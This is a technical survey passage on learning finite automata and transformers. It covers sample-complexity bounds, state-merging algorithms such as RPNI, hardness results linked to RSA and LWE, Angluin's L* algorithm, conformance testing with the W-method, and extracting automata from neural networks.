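- detecting whether all k letters of an alphabet have occurred, for k of 10, 12, 15 and 20
- listing the letters that have followed earlier occurrences of the current letter, for alphabets of 5 to 8 letters

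Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 32-bit numbers by gradient descent, using 10 random seeds per setting. They kept only the runs in which the model got every training label right. To study the tradeoff between the length and number of training words, they tested the models on words five times as long as those in training. Longer training words greatly reduced the number needed, as the theory predicts. Tasks that need a larger teacher required more and longer training words. The student's size made little difference, although the bounds grow with it.

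The experiments support the shape of the bounds but not their size. One formula for C contains the number of values a variable can take, raised to the power of the head's vector size plus one. For 32-bit numbers and vectors of size 64, this alone is about 10^626. The other formula also contains a large constant that depends on the precision. Henry and colleagues call the size of these constants their main limitation and suggest that heavily rounded networks might allow realistic values.

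Henry and colleagues also describe a 2026 paper by Georg Zetzsche and colleagues, which gives exponential bounds on the number of training words for two fragments of C-RASP, including the positive fragment. Those bounds depend on program size, and a small transformer may correspond to a large program, so the two sets of bounds aren't directly comparable.

### What the bounds imply for gradient training

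None of these theorems describes gradient descent, the method used to train real transformers. Chen and colleagues study the minimum-complexity learner, which returns the smallest description that fits the sample and which they acknowledge is computationally intractable in general. Henry and colleagues study two idealised learners. One returns any transformer that fits the data. The other draws transformers at random until one fits, which favours functions that many settings of the weights can produce. They write that neither is a full model of learning.

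Yang and colleagues argue that the negative results also apply to gradient training. Their learner sees every word up to some length and fits the labels perfectly, so if length generalisation is hard even then, it should be harder for gradient descent on limited data. In experiments they cite, transformers trained on words of length up to 50 stayed accurate up to length 150, and transformers trained on words of length up to 40 stayed accurate up to length 500. Accuracy always fell at some greater length, even though the networks were large enough to represent a correct solution. Yang and colleagues suggest that one reason for such failures is that any learner may need training words too long to be practical.

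This argument applies to guarantees that cover every target of a given size, because if two transformers agree on all the training words, no training method can be right for both. Gradient descent may still succeed on a particular task, since the worst case may involve programs that encode Diophantine equations, which people don't train networks on. A learner that favours common targets can identify them from short words. Henry and colleagues cite a 2025 result on another kind of model, in which gradient descent sometimes generalised better than random sampling.

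The bounds are more informative for a specific task when the class of possible answers is small. Recognising words with more 1s than 0s takes a one-layer program with constants up to 2. By the calculation above, words of length up to 3T² = 12 are enough to separate it from the other programs of that kind. If a transformer trained on all words up to length 12 gets longer ones wrong, the data ruled out every other such program, and the error comes from the training method's bias toward some more complicated function. Longer training words may still help, but no theorem here predicts by how much.

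It is also unclear which model of rounding fits real transformers. Computers use a fixed number of bits, which favours the fixed-precision model and its exponential bound. Yet Henry and colleagues point to experiments in which transformers learned to recognise a majority of one letter, or brackets nested to a limited depth, and stayed accurate on longer words. C-RASP can represent both languages at every length, but fixed-precision transformers can't. Henry and colleagues leave open whether some natural class between the two has a practical bound.

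## Learning an automaton from a small or random sample

To identify every DFA with at most 20 states over two letters, a complete sample has to contain all words of up to 38 letters, about 550 billion in total. For any one target that needs exactly 20 states, 779 well-chosen words are enough. Such a set of labelled words is called a characteristic sample of the target, and fast algorithms can learn the right DFA from it. But choosing the words requires knowing the target. Learning from words that were not chosen for this purpose can be very hard, even though testing two DFAs for equivalence is easy.

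### A sample built for one target

Suppose the target's minimal DFA has n ≥ 2 states and an alphabet of k letters. The sample consists of three sets of words.

1. Each state has an access word, the shortest word that leads to it from the start state. If there are several, the alphabetically first one counts. The start state's access word is the empty word.
2. The extensions are the access words with one more letter added, for every letter.
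3. The endings are words that tell the states apart. For any two states, at least one ending leads from one of them to acceptance and from the other to rejection.

The sample consists of every access word and every extension, each followed by every ending, with the labels that the target gives them.

Removing the last letter of an access word leaves another access word. Every access word except the empty one is therefore also an extension, so the two sets contain at most kn + 1 words between them. The first ending is the empty word, which separates the accepting states from the rejecting ones. As long as two states remain unseparated, we add a word that separates them. Each new ending increases the number of groups of unseparated states by at least one, so n − 1 endings are enough. The sample therefore has at most (kn + 1)(n − 1) words. For 20 states and two letters, that is 41 × 19 = 779.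 No word needs more than 2n − 2 letters, the same limit as for a complete sample.

For example, the words over {a, b} with an even number of a's have a two-state DFA. The access words are the empty word ε and a, the extensions are a, b, aa and ab, and the only ending is ε. The sample has five words, of which the target accepts ε, b and aa and rejects a and ab.

No other language with a DFA of at most n states fits the sample. Let M be any DFA of at most n states that fits it.

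- After two different access words, M must be in different states, because some ending gives them different labels. M therefore has exactly n states, one for each access word.
- After an extension, M must be in the state of some access word u. The extension and u then have the same labels with every ending. Since the endings tell the target's states apart, the extension leads to u's state in the target too, so the arrows of M match the target's.
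- The labels with the empty ending show that M accepts in the same states as the target.

M is therefore the target with its states renamed. Chen and colleagues' learner for DFAs uses the same idea but compares the records of all words of at most c letters, which is far more words than one target needs.

The access words and the endings both come from the target's transition table. Without the table, we would need words that work for every possible target. A language containing a single word of at most 18 letters has a DFA with at most 20 states, and only that word distinguishes it from the empty language. Any fixed set of words that identifies every target with at most 20 states must therefore contain all 524,287 binary words of up to 18 letters.

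The count of 779 also holds only if the size limit is exact. If the target is the empty language and the learner knows that one state is enough, a single label identifies it. If the learner knows only that the target has at most 20 states, it again needs labels for all 524,287 words to rule out the alternatives.

### Learning by merging states

José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) in 1992. The algorithm builds a large automaton that fits the sample, then shrinks it by merging states.

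1. Build a tree with one state for each beginning of a sample word. Mark the states of the sample words as accepting or rejecting, and leave the others unmarked.
2. Colour the start state red and the states one letter away from it blue. Red states will be in the final DFA, and blue states are the next candidates for merging.
3. Take the blue state with the shortest word, using alphabetical order to break ties, and try to merge it with each red state in turn. If a merged state has two arrows for the same letter, merge the states they lead to as well, and repeat until the machine is deterministic. If an accepting and a rejecting state would have to merge, undo the attempt.
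4. Keep the first merge that works. If none does, colour the blue state red. Then colour blue any uncoloured states one letter away from a red state.
5. Go back to step 3 until there are no blue states.

Suppose the target is "an even number of a's" over the alphabet {a}, and the sample contains ε and aa as accepted words and a as a rejected one. The tree has three states in a row.

| Blue state | Attempted merge | Result |
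|---|---|---|
| a | with ε | one accepts and the other rejects, so a turns red |
| aa | with ε | both accept, so they merge |

The arrow from a now leads back to ε, and the result is the two-state DFA for the target.

If we remove the rejected word, the state a is still in the tree, because aa begins with a, but it has no label, so merging it with ε causes no conflict. The merged state has two arrows for the letter a, one to itself and one to aa, so aa has to merge too. This leaves one accepting state with a loop, which accepts every word. Without rejected words, RPNI always merges everything into one state.

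Given the complete sample up to length 5 for machine B from the first section, RPNI returns machine A, because it tries to merge the fifth state with the first before trying to merge it with the second. Adding a single word to the sample, the rejected word of six a's, rules out the merge with the first state, and RPNI then returns B.

RPNI returns the correct DFA whenever the sample contains the characteristic sample above. Correct merges never cause a conflict, because the target DFA fits all the labels. Merging an access word u with an extension v that leads to a different state always causes a conflict, because the sample contains ue and ve with different labels for some ending e, and the merge would send both words to the same state. The same argument shows that additional labelled words do not change the result.

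*Polynomial characteristic sets for DFA identification* (2012) gives a condition on the order of merging that guarantees a characteristic sample of polynomial size. EDSM, a popular variant that first makes the merge supported by the most sample words, has no such guarantee, though *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls it the state of the art for learning DFAs from given examples. State merging also works for automata whose arrows carry conditions on letters instead of single letters. For one class of these, *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) proves that polynomial characteristic samples exist and can be computed from the target in polynomial time.

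### State merging on a benchmark

Soubki and Heinz (2023), in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, tested RPNI, EDSM and ALERGIA on 1,140 regular languages. The training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 labelled words. Half of the test words belonged to the language, so guessing would score 50%. The algorithms' average accuracy was 58.5% with the smallest training sets and only 65.5% with the largest. Accuracy was about 54% when each test word in the language was paired with a word outside it that differed by one edit. Neural networks did better on average in an earlier study of the same benchmark.

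The training sets Soubki and Heinz used had no words shorter than 20 letters. When they added fewer than 1,000 shorter words, RPNI and EDSM gained nearly 15 percentage points.

Short words help RPNI from its first step, when it tries to merge the state for a with the state for the empty word. To prevent this merge, the sample needs two words with different labels that become identical once we remove any leading a's. Among 100,000 random words of 20 to 29 letters over a four-letter alphabet, the chance that any two words match in this way is less than 1 in 10,000. RPNI therefore almost always merges the two states, whether or not they are equivalent, and every later merge builds on the result. Anyone who can choose the training words should include all the short ones. If a target over a two-letter alphabet has access words of at most five letters and endings of at most two, the 511 words of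 up to eight letters contain its whole characteristic sample.

### Which kinds of description have small characteristic samples

In 1997, de la Higuera, in *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, turned these properties of DFAs into a general criterion. A kind of description meets it if some learner has both of these properties:

- The learner's running time is polynomial in the total number of letters in the sample.
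- Every target has a characteristic sample whose total number of letters is polynomial in the size of the target's description. The learner returns a correct description whenever the sample contains this set.

DFAs meet the criterion. For a DFA with 20 states and a two-letter alphabet, the 779 words have at most 29,602 letters in total. De la Higuera proved that nondeterministic automata, linear grammars and context-free grammars do not meet the criterion.

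If two descriptions p and q define different languages, their combined characteristic samples contain at least one word that distinguishes p from q. Otherwise the combined set would be consistent with both languages, and the learner would have to return both for the same data. So if characteristic samples have polynomial size, the shortest distinguishing words have polynomial length.

For linear grammars, no computable function bounds the length of the shortest distinguishing words, so no polynomial does either. NFAs have no polynomial bound because, in the automata built from cycles of prime lengths, the product of the cycle lengths grows faster than any polynomial in their sum as we add cycles.

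De la Higuera's negative result also covers simple deterministic grammars, which correspond to pushdown automata with one state that read a letter at every move. Equivalence of these grammars can be decided in polynomial time, but this doesn't guarantee small samples, because the words that distinguish two grammars can be exponentially long. For example, the rules A₀ → a and Aₖ → aAₖ₋₁Aₖ₋₁ use the same doubling as the pushdown automaton in an earlier section, and the only word they produce from A₂₀ has 2,097,151 letters.

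### The smallest automaton that fits

Finding the smallest DFA that fits an arbitrary sample can be very hard. Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide, given labelled words and a number c, whether some DFA with at most c states fits them all. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (that P ≠ NP). Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a fitting DFA whose size is at most the square, the cube or any other fixed power of the smallest possible size.

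RPNI runs in polynomial time, so, as *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) points out, its result is not always the smallest. For example, suppose ε, aa and ba are accepted and b and baa are rejected. The two-state DFA for words of even length fits this sample. But RPNI first merges a with ε, which causes no conflict and adds a loop for the letter a at the start state. The states b and ba then cannot merge with ε or with each other, so the result has three states. Adding a as a rejected word prevents the first merge, and RPNI then finds a two-state DFA.

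These results apply to samples with gaps. Given a complete sample up to length 2n − 2, a program can construct an n-state DFA by comparing records. This takes time polynomial in the size of the sample, but the sample is exponentially large. The minimum-complexity learner therefore needs either a huge sample or, as far as anyone knows, a huge amount of computing time.

### Random labelled words

If words are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and correctly labelled, and a small error rate on further words from that distribution is acceptable, a modest amount of data is enough. There are about 10^58 DFAs with 20 states and two letters. One that is wrong on more than 1% of random words has a chance of less than 10^−60 of fitting 13,800 of them. The chance that any DFA this inaccurate fits is therefore below 1%, so a 20-state DFA that fits all 13,800 words is almost certainly at least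 99% accurate.

The obstacle is finding such a DFA in a reasonable time. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that this can be as hard as breaking RSA encryption. Their result covers learners that return any predictor, not only a DFA, even if the predictor only has to be slightly better than guessing.

RSA uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. For example, with 33 = 3 × 11, one can encrypt a number x by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. The secret key is the exponent 7, which reverses the encryption.

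1. Anyone can produce labelled examples. Encrypting x = 5 gives 26, because 125 leaves remainder 26. The example is a word that lists 26 and its repeated squares, which leave remainders 16 and 25, and its label states that x is odd.
2. Some DFA gives all the correct labels. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, multiplying 26, 16 and 25 and taking the remainder gives back 5. For large keys, a DFA of polynomial size with the secret exponent built into its table can do this calculation, provided that the word repeats the list many times. The repetition makes up for the DFA's small memory.
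3. A learner that predicts the labels of new words can tell from an encrypted number whether the original was odd. Being right slightly more often than chance is already enough to recover the whole number.

A fast learner for DFAs would therefore break RSA. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) restates the theorem for DFAs that accept only words of one fixed length. Its version also covers factoring products of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 33.

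At the start of December 2026, no fast method for breaking RSA on ordinary computers was publicly known. In September, an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. The record came from better use of computing capacity, not a new algorithm. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that ordinary computers still can't break 2,048-bit keys. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes claims in late November that an AI company had found a much faster method, but there was no evidence for them. A large quantum computer could break RSA with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one.

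The obstacle to learning doesn't depend on RSA alone, because the same argument works for any public-key system in which a small DFA can decrypt a message. One example is encryption based on learning with errors (LWE), a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The secret key is a list of numbers. To decrypt one bit, the receiver multiplies each number in the encrypted message by the matching secret number, adds the products modulo a fixed number q, and checks whether the total is close to 0 or to q/2. A DFA can do this with about q states for each digit of the encrypted message, because its state only has to record its position and the running total.

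In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for versions of LWE with additional algebraic structure. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that these versions no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical so far. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no better attack, quantum or classical, on the unstructured version. The DFA above needs only the unstructured version, so fast learning of DFAs from random words appears to be out of reach even for quantum computers.

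This is a worst-case result, and people rarely need to learn a DFA that decrypts messages. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that heuristic methods often work well in practice.

### Accepted words alone

In many applications, the learner sees only words in the language, such as sentences people have written. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify in the limit, from accepted words alone, a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. His argument also applies to much smaller classes, such as the one that contains the set of all words and, for each t, the set of all words shorter than t.

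Before showing any word of length t, the teacher repeats the shorter words until the learner guesses "all words shorter than t". The learner must eventually make this guess, or it would fail to learn that language. Each new length therefore makes the learner change its guess again, so it never settles on "all words".

This happens under every encoding of the class, including binary numbers, for which the equivalence problem is trivial.

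Dana Angluin found the exact condition in 1980. Every language L in the class must have a tell-tale, a finite set of words from L such that no proper subset of L in the class contains the whole set. For "all words shorter than t", any one word of length t − 1 is a tell-tale. "All words" has none, because any finite set of words is contained in "all words shorter than t" for a large enough t. If we remove "all words" from the class, a learner can succeed by guessing all words no longer than the longest one seen.

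Stephan's *Advanced Automata Theory 11 Regular Languages and Learning Theory* describes a general learner based on tell-tales. The learner goes through a list of descriptions and returns the first one whose tell-tale has appeared in full and whose language contains every word seen so far.

To see why this works, suppose the target is L and its first description is number e. The tell-tale of L appears after finitely many words. Any earlier description on the list defines a different language K. If K's tell-tale contains a word outside L, that word never appears, so the learner never returns K. If the whole tell-tale is in L, L can't be a proper subset of K, so L contains a word that is not in K, and K is ruled out once that word appears. From some point on, the learner always returns description e.

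Stephan proves that a class of regular languages is learnable exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale, provided that one automaton can read a description and a word side by side and decide membership. For more general classes, a program must also be able to list the words of each tell-tale.

Limiting the number of states makes learning from accepted words possible again, because every language in a finite class has a tell-tale. The learner can return a DFA with at most c states whose language contains all the words seen, chosen so that no other such DFA accepts a proper subset of that language. It is certain to be right once it has seen every accepted word of up to c² − 1 letters, because words up to that length are enough to test containment. For c = 4, it needs words of up to 15 letters, compared with 6 for labelled words.

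But the learner can't know when it has seen enough. If the target is the language of words made only of 1s, every accepted word also belongs to the language of all words over {0, 1}, so no accepted word can rule out the larger language. The learner guesses correctly because it prefers the smaller one.

### Labels for the possible next letters

Many language models generate text by choosing each next symbol from a short list of likely ones, so besides accepted words, one can see which symbols are possible at each point and whether the text may end there. Bhattamishra and colleagues studied what a learner can do with this information. For every prefix of an accepted word, the learner gets labels showing whether the prefix is itself in the language and, for each letter, whether some accepted word continues the prefix with that letter.

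In the example of words made only of 1s, the labels on the empty word are enough to settle the question. They show that no word in the language starts with 0, which rules out the language of all words.

Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that these labels are enough to separate any two different minimal DFAs, as long as the target language isn't empty.

- If the target accepts z, then z is an accepted word on which the labels differ.
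- If the target rejects z but accepts some longer word that begins with z, the labels on that longer word differ at the point where z ends.
- If the target accepts no word that begins with z, some letter of z is the first to make acceptance impossible. Take the part of z before this letter and extend it to an accepted word. At that point the target's label for the letter is "impossible", while the other DFA's label is "possible", because it accepts z.

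A finite set of accepted words with these labels can therefore identify a target among all DFAs of a given size. Bhattamishra and colleagues choose one word for each rival DFA, and expect that a much smaller set would be enough. The characteristic sample provides such a set, because for each of its words, one of the three cases above gives an accepted word from whose labels we can tell whether the target accepts the original word. So (kn + 1)(n − 1) accepted words are enough, which is again 779 for 20 states and two letters.

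For some languages, next-letter labels greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the accepted words are those of N binary digits in which certain digits have prescribed values. A learner with ordinary labels needs a number of examples proportional to N. With next-letter labels, one accepted word is enough, because at each prescribed digit the labels show that the other value is impossible.

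In general, however, the labels don't make learning from random words easier. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved this by converting an ordinary learning problem into one with these labels. They start with any language of words with N binary digits, such as the four-digit words whose first and third digits are 1. They then define a new language of words with N+1 digits, which accepts a word if its last digit is 1 or if its first N digits form a word of the original language. The new language therefore contains every N-digit word followed by a 1.

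At every step before the last digit, both digits are possible and the word can't end yet, so the labels give no information about the original language. At the last step, 1 is always possible, and 0 is possible exactly when the first N digits are in the original language. For example, 0 is possible after 1010 but not after 1000. The only informative label is therefore the one for 0 at the last step, which is the same as the ordinary label of the original word.

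The new DFA has at most N + 1 more states than the old one. Anyone with ordinary labelled words can add a 1 to each, fill in the next-letter labels and give them to a learner designed for such labels. If that learner were fast, it would therefore also learn quickly from ordinary labels, which would break RSA. The same is true if the learner also gets rejected words with the same kind of labels.

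## Checking a learned automaton against a system whose rules are unknown

A learned DFA often models a running system, such as a network protocol, a bank card or a neural network. Someone checking the model can run the system on any word and see whether it accepts, but has no transition table for it. The product search and Hopcroft–Karp need transition tables for both machines, so they don't apply. Moore proved that experiments alone can't rule out every larger machine, so the check also needs an assumption about which words matter or how large the system can be.

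### Angluin's L*

L*, the learning algorithm Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the target accepts a particular word. An equivalence query tests whether the learner's current guess is exactly right, and returns either "yes" or a counterexample, a word on which the guess and the target differ.

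The learner keeps a table with words as rows and endings as columns. Each entry is the target's label for the row's word followed by the column's ending. As in the characteristic sample, the row words are access words and their one-letter extensions, but here there is one access word for each state found so far.

1. Start with the empty word as the only access word and the only ending.
2. Fill in the table with membership queries. If an extension's row differs from the row of every access word, the extension leads to a new state, so make it an access word and repeat this step.
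3. Build a DFA with one state for each access word. A letter leads from an access word to the access word whose row matches that of the extension.
4. Ask an equivalence query. If the answer is "yes", stop. Otherwise, use the counterexample to find a new ending, add it as a column and go back to step 2.

Angluin's original version handled a counterexample by adding all its beginnings as rows. A later method by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire, which *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) summarises, finds a single useful ending with about log₂ ℓ membership queries for a counterexample of ℓ letters.

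Suppose the target is the language from the first section, in which no word has two b's in a row. It contains the empty word ε, a and b, so all the rows are the same and the first guess is a one-state DFA that accepts everything. Suppose the counterexample is abba. The method replaces longer and longer prefixes of this word with the access word of the state that the guess reaches on them. The guess has only one state, so the access word is always ε.

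| Letters replaced | Remaining word | Target's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | abba | reject |
| 1 | bba | reject |
| 2 | ba | accept |
| 3 | a | accept |
| 4 | ε | accept |

The first and last labels always differ, so the label changes somewhere in between, and a binary search finds where. Here it takes two queries, on ba and bba. In the guess, b and ε lead to the same state, but the target rejects bba and accepts ba, so the ending ba separates them. Adding ba as a column gives the table below.

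| Word | Followed by ε | Followed by ba | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept | access word |
| b | accept | reject | access word |
| bb | reject | reject | access word |
| a | accept | accept | same row as ε |
| ba | accept | accept | same row as ε |
| bba | reject | reject | same row as bb |
| bbb | reject | reject | same row as bb |

The new column makes b a second state. The row of bb then matches neither the row of ε nor that of b, so bb becomes a third state. The resulting DFA is correct, and the second equivalence query returns "yes". The run uses 12 membership queries.

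Any two access words have different rows, so they lead to different states of the target's minimal DFA. The guess therefore never has more states than that DFA, and every counterexample adds at least one state. If the minimal DFA has n states, the learner needs at most n equivalence queries, including the final "yes". The bound on membership queries in lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) is about 1,400 for 20 states, a two-letter alphabet and counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters.

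### Why both kinds of query are necessary

Suppose the target language contains a single 20-letter word over a two-letter alphabet, so its DFA has 22 states. With membership queries alone, a learner may have to try 1,048,575 words. Angluin showed in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) that this is still true if the learner can also ask equivalence queries but receives only "yes" or "no" in reply. With counterexamples the problem is easy, because L* first guesses a DFA that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the target word.

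Equivalence queries alone do not let a learner identify DFAs in polynomial time either, as Angluin proved in 1990 (recounted in Fisman, 2018, *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*). The teacher may return counterexamples that give the learner almost no information.

One family of targets that shows this uses words of 100 blocks, each made of two 100-bit halves. Each target has one chosen position per block, and it accepts a word if the two halves of every block have the same bit at that block's position. There are 100^100 such targets, each with a DFA of about 30,000 states.

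- All the targets accept a word in which the two halves of every block are identical. If the guess rejects such a word, the teacher can return it, and it rules out no target.
- Suppose the guess accepts all these words and has at most a million states. There are more than a million possible halves of which any two differ in at least a quarter of their bits. Two of them, x and y, must lead the guess to the same state. After the block xy, the guess is then in the same state as after yy. Repeating this for every block gives a word that the guess accepts and at least a quarter of the chosen positions in each block would reject. Only about 1 in 3 trillion targets accept it, so returning it rules out only those.

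A learner restricted to guesses of this size may therefore need trillions of equivalence queries. With membership queries, it can take a word that every target accepts and flip one bit at a time in the left halves. The system rejects the changed word exactly when the flipped bit is at a chosen position, so 10,000 queries identify the target.

The result also depends on how the teacher chooses counterexamples. Ibarra and Jiang (1988), in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, proved that equivalence queries are enough for polynomial-time learning if the teacher always returns the lexicographically first counterexample. Always returning a shortest counterexample is not enough.

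### Random words in place of an equivalence query

When we can only run the target system, nobody can answer an equivalence query. Angluin's learner instead draws random words and compares the system's labels with those of its guess. The first disagreement serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner returns its guess.

For an error rate e and a failure probability d, a learner can replace the i-th equivalence query with a test on (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2) random words, rounded up. With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this is 369 words for the first query and 993 for the tenth. The first twenty queries take about 20,600 words in total.

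A guess that is wrong on more than a fraction e of random words passes the i-th test with probability at most d/2^i. These probabilities add up to less than d, however many queries the learner makes. So in this example, with probability at least 95%, the final DFA is wrong on at most 1% of words drawn from the test distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover other distributions.

If a system accepts only one 20-letter word over two letters, a test of 369 random words of that length has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of including it. The learner therefore almost always returns the DFA that rejects everything. That DFA easily meets the guarantee because it is wrong on only about one in a million of these words. But if the accepted word is a password that opens a back door, the model lacks the one behaviour that matters. A 95% chance of finding the word requires about 3.1 million random draws.

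With sampling, the learner might also never stop if the system's language isn't regular, since each new counterexample leads to a larger DFA that is still wrong. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) notes this problem and sets a maximum number of rounds in its version of the algorithm.

### Test sets that are complete up to a size limit

Engineers who check an implementation against a specification call the task conformance testing. The W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed in the 1970s, produces a finite set of test words that detects every difference, provided that the system has at most m states. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it as follows. Let n be the number of states in the learned minimal DFA, and let k = m − n be the number of extra states that the system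 may have. Every test word has three parts:

- an access word for one of the n states
- any word of at most k + 1 letters
- an ending from a set that separates every two states of the learned DFA

The tests compare the system with the learned DFA on all these words. If the system has at most m states and passes them all, it is equivalent to the DFA.

1. The access words lead the system to at least n different states, because the endings give them different labels. While some state remains unreached, allowing one more letter reaches at least one new state. So the access words followed by at most k letters reach all the system's states.
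2. Every state of the system matches exactly one state of the DFA on all the endings.
3. The last of the k + 1 letters tests every arrow of the system. Each arrow leads to a state that matches the right state of the DFA. The two machines therefore stay in matching states on words of any length, and matching states agree on acceptance.

For 20 learned states and two letters, there are at most 41 access words and extensions in total, and at most 19 endings. The number of tests then depends on the assumed limit on the number of states in the unknown system.

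| Assumed maximum states in the system | Test words, at most |
|---|---|
| 20 | 779 |
| 21 | 2,337 |
| 25 | 49,077 |
| 30 | 1,594,613 |
| 40 | 1,633,680,629 |

Each extra state roughly doubles the number. At 1,000 words per second, the tests for 30 states take 27 minutes and those for 40 states take 19 days. (Many of the combinations give the same word, and removing the repeats cuts the last three figures by nearly half.)

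The 779 words for m = 20 are the characteristic sample from the previous section. Testing them after L* adds no information, because the L* table already contains all their labels. Only tests that allow for extra states can find a mistake.

In the run with no two b's in a row, the 12 membership queries already form the complete test set for m = 3, but none of them contains aa. A four-state system that rejects every word with two equal letters in a row would therefore give the same 12 answers, and the three-state DFA would wrongly pass a check with m = 3. The test set for m = 4 has 27 words, including aa, which the DFA accepts and the four-state system rejects.

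The conclusion that the model and the system are equivalent therefore depends on m, the assumed maximum number of states in the system. If the 20-state model passes the tests for m = 25, either it is equivalent to the system or the system has at least 26 states. A report of the result should state the limit and the reason for believing it. The tests also assume that the system returns to its start state before each word and always gives the same answer to the same word.

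Hardware limits on the number of states are usually too large to use. One byte of memory allows 256 states, and with 20 learned states the bound is then about 10^74 tests. In practice, people choose m by guessing how many states the learner could have missed.

The size limit is stricter than the proof requires. Steps 2 and 3 need only that every state of the system can be reached by some access word followed by at most k letters. With 20 learned states and k = 5, a system with as many as 671 states can satisfy this condition. The system with the 20-letter password doesn't satisfy it for k = 5 if the learned DFA has one state, because the system's accepting state is 20 letters from the start. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proves that Wp and HSI, two variants of the W-method that need fewer tests, are also complete for much larger classes of systems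 than the size limit suggests. It leaves open how often faulty implementations of real systems belong to these classes.

Other kinds of system need a modified test set. Kocsis and colleagues extended the W-method to nondeterministic automata and to weighted automata, which assign each word a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that the W, Wp and HSI test sets can be incomplete for some classes of system unless their endings separate states in a stronger sense.

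### Using more information to ask fewer questions

Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, note that most interactions with a system go into testing guesses rather than building them. They reduced the number of interactions by using knowledge of errors. In many network protocols, for example, every message sent after the connection closes returns an error, so letters after the first error are redundant. In their small example, seven test words with 18 letters in total shrink to 11 letters. With a reference automaton that specifies exactly which words cause errors, a single two-letter word is enough.

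The largest model in their experiments had 115 states and came from a machine for making computer chips. With an exact reference, their algorithm learned it using 8,368 letters on average. The standard algorithm exceeded the budget of one million letters after finding only 27 states. These counts leave out the letters used in the final equivalence test, which would confirm that the model is correct.

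A wrong reference can lead to a wrong model. In tests on 18 implementations of the TLS security protocol, Kruger and colleagues altered four transitions in a correct reference. An algorithm that treated every word the reference excluded as an error then learned an incorrect model in 55.6% of runs. With references learned from 10,000 random traces, it learned an incorrect model in 87.1% of runs.

A parser, a program that checks whether its input has the right format, can often give more information than a membership query does. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* uses this in PL*, a version of L* with prefix queries, which return one of three answers: the word is valid, some continuation of it is valid, or no continuation is. In the run above, the third answer for bb would make the last four of the 12 membership queries unnecessary, since they all test words that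 begin with bb. PL* always needs fewer queries than L* for languages in which some words have no valid continuation. Without a teacher, it still has to replace equivalence queries with random tests.

*Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) instead gives the learner a rule about the target, for example that regrouping the parts of an expression doesn't change the answer. With sampled equivalence queries, the rule raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 96.7% and average learning time from 6.2 to 8.2 seconds.

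### Extracting automata from neural networks

To see what language a neural network has learned, one can run L* with the network as the unknown system, but a useful limit on the number of states is rarely available. A recurrent network reads a word letter by letter and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. If that list holds 64 numbers of 32 bits each, the network has at most 2^2,048 states. Transformers that compute attention sums exactly can define languages that aren't regular, so they may have no limit. Checks of the extracted automaton therefore usually rely on random tests.

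da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, used sampled equivalence queries on a transformer trained to recognise correctly nested brackets. Their learners build automata that read trees, which can represent nesting. An earlier method for recurrent networks searched the hidden states for counterexamples, which doesn't work for transformers.

One of the two learners recorded every badly nested word as rejected without running the network on it. It stopped after 136 queries with a two-state automaton that yielded exactly the rules for correctly nested brackets. The other learner ran the network on badly nested words too. The network accepted the word in 9,535 of 12,001 such queries, and the resulting automaton had 53 states. The two learners' results agreed on a sample of correctly nested words.

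The first learner's result looked perfect because its assumptions ruled out the network's mistakes. The network accepted words with too many opening brackets and words with too many closing ones. The figures don't give an error rate, because the learner chose the queries and several trees can represent the same word.

Looking inside a recurrent network can make the size limit unnecessary. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds a DFA with one state for each hidden state that the network reaches. If two words lead to exactly the same hidden state, every continuation has the same effect after either word. The search is complete once every letter leads from each known hidden state to a known one, and the DFA then agrees with the network on all words. Merging hidden states that are only close loses this guarantee, because small differences can grow as the network reads more letters.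 *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) works from recorded runs instead of queries, and its automata can read letters from infinite alphabets, such as the lists of numbers that many recurrent networks take as input.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to translate text-generating transformers into weighted automata, but the translation has exponential complexity. The paper cites this as a reason why nobody has yet used automata to verify practical language models.
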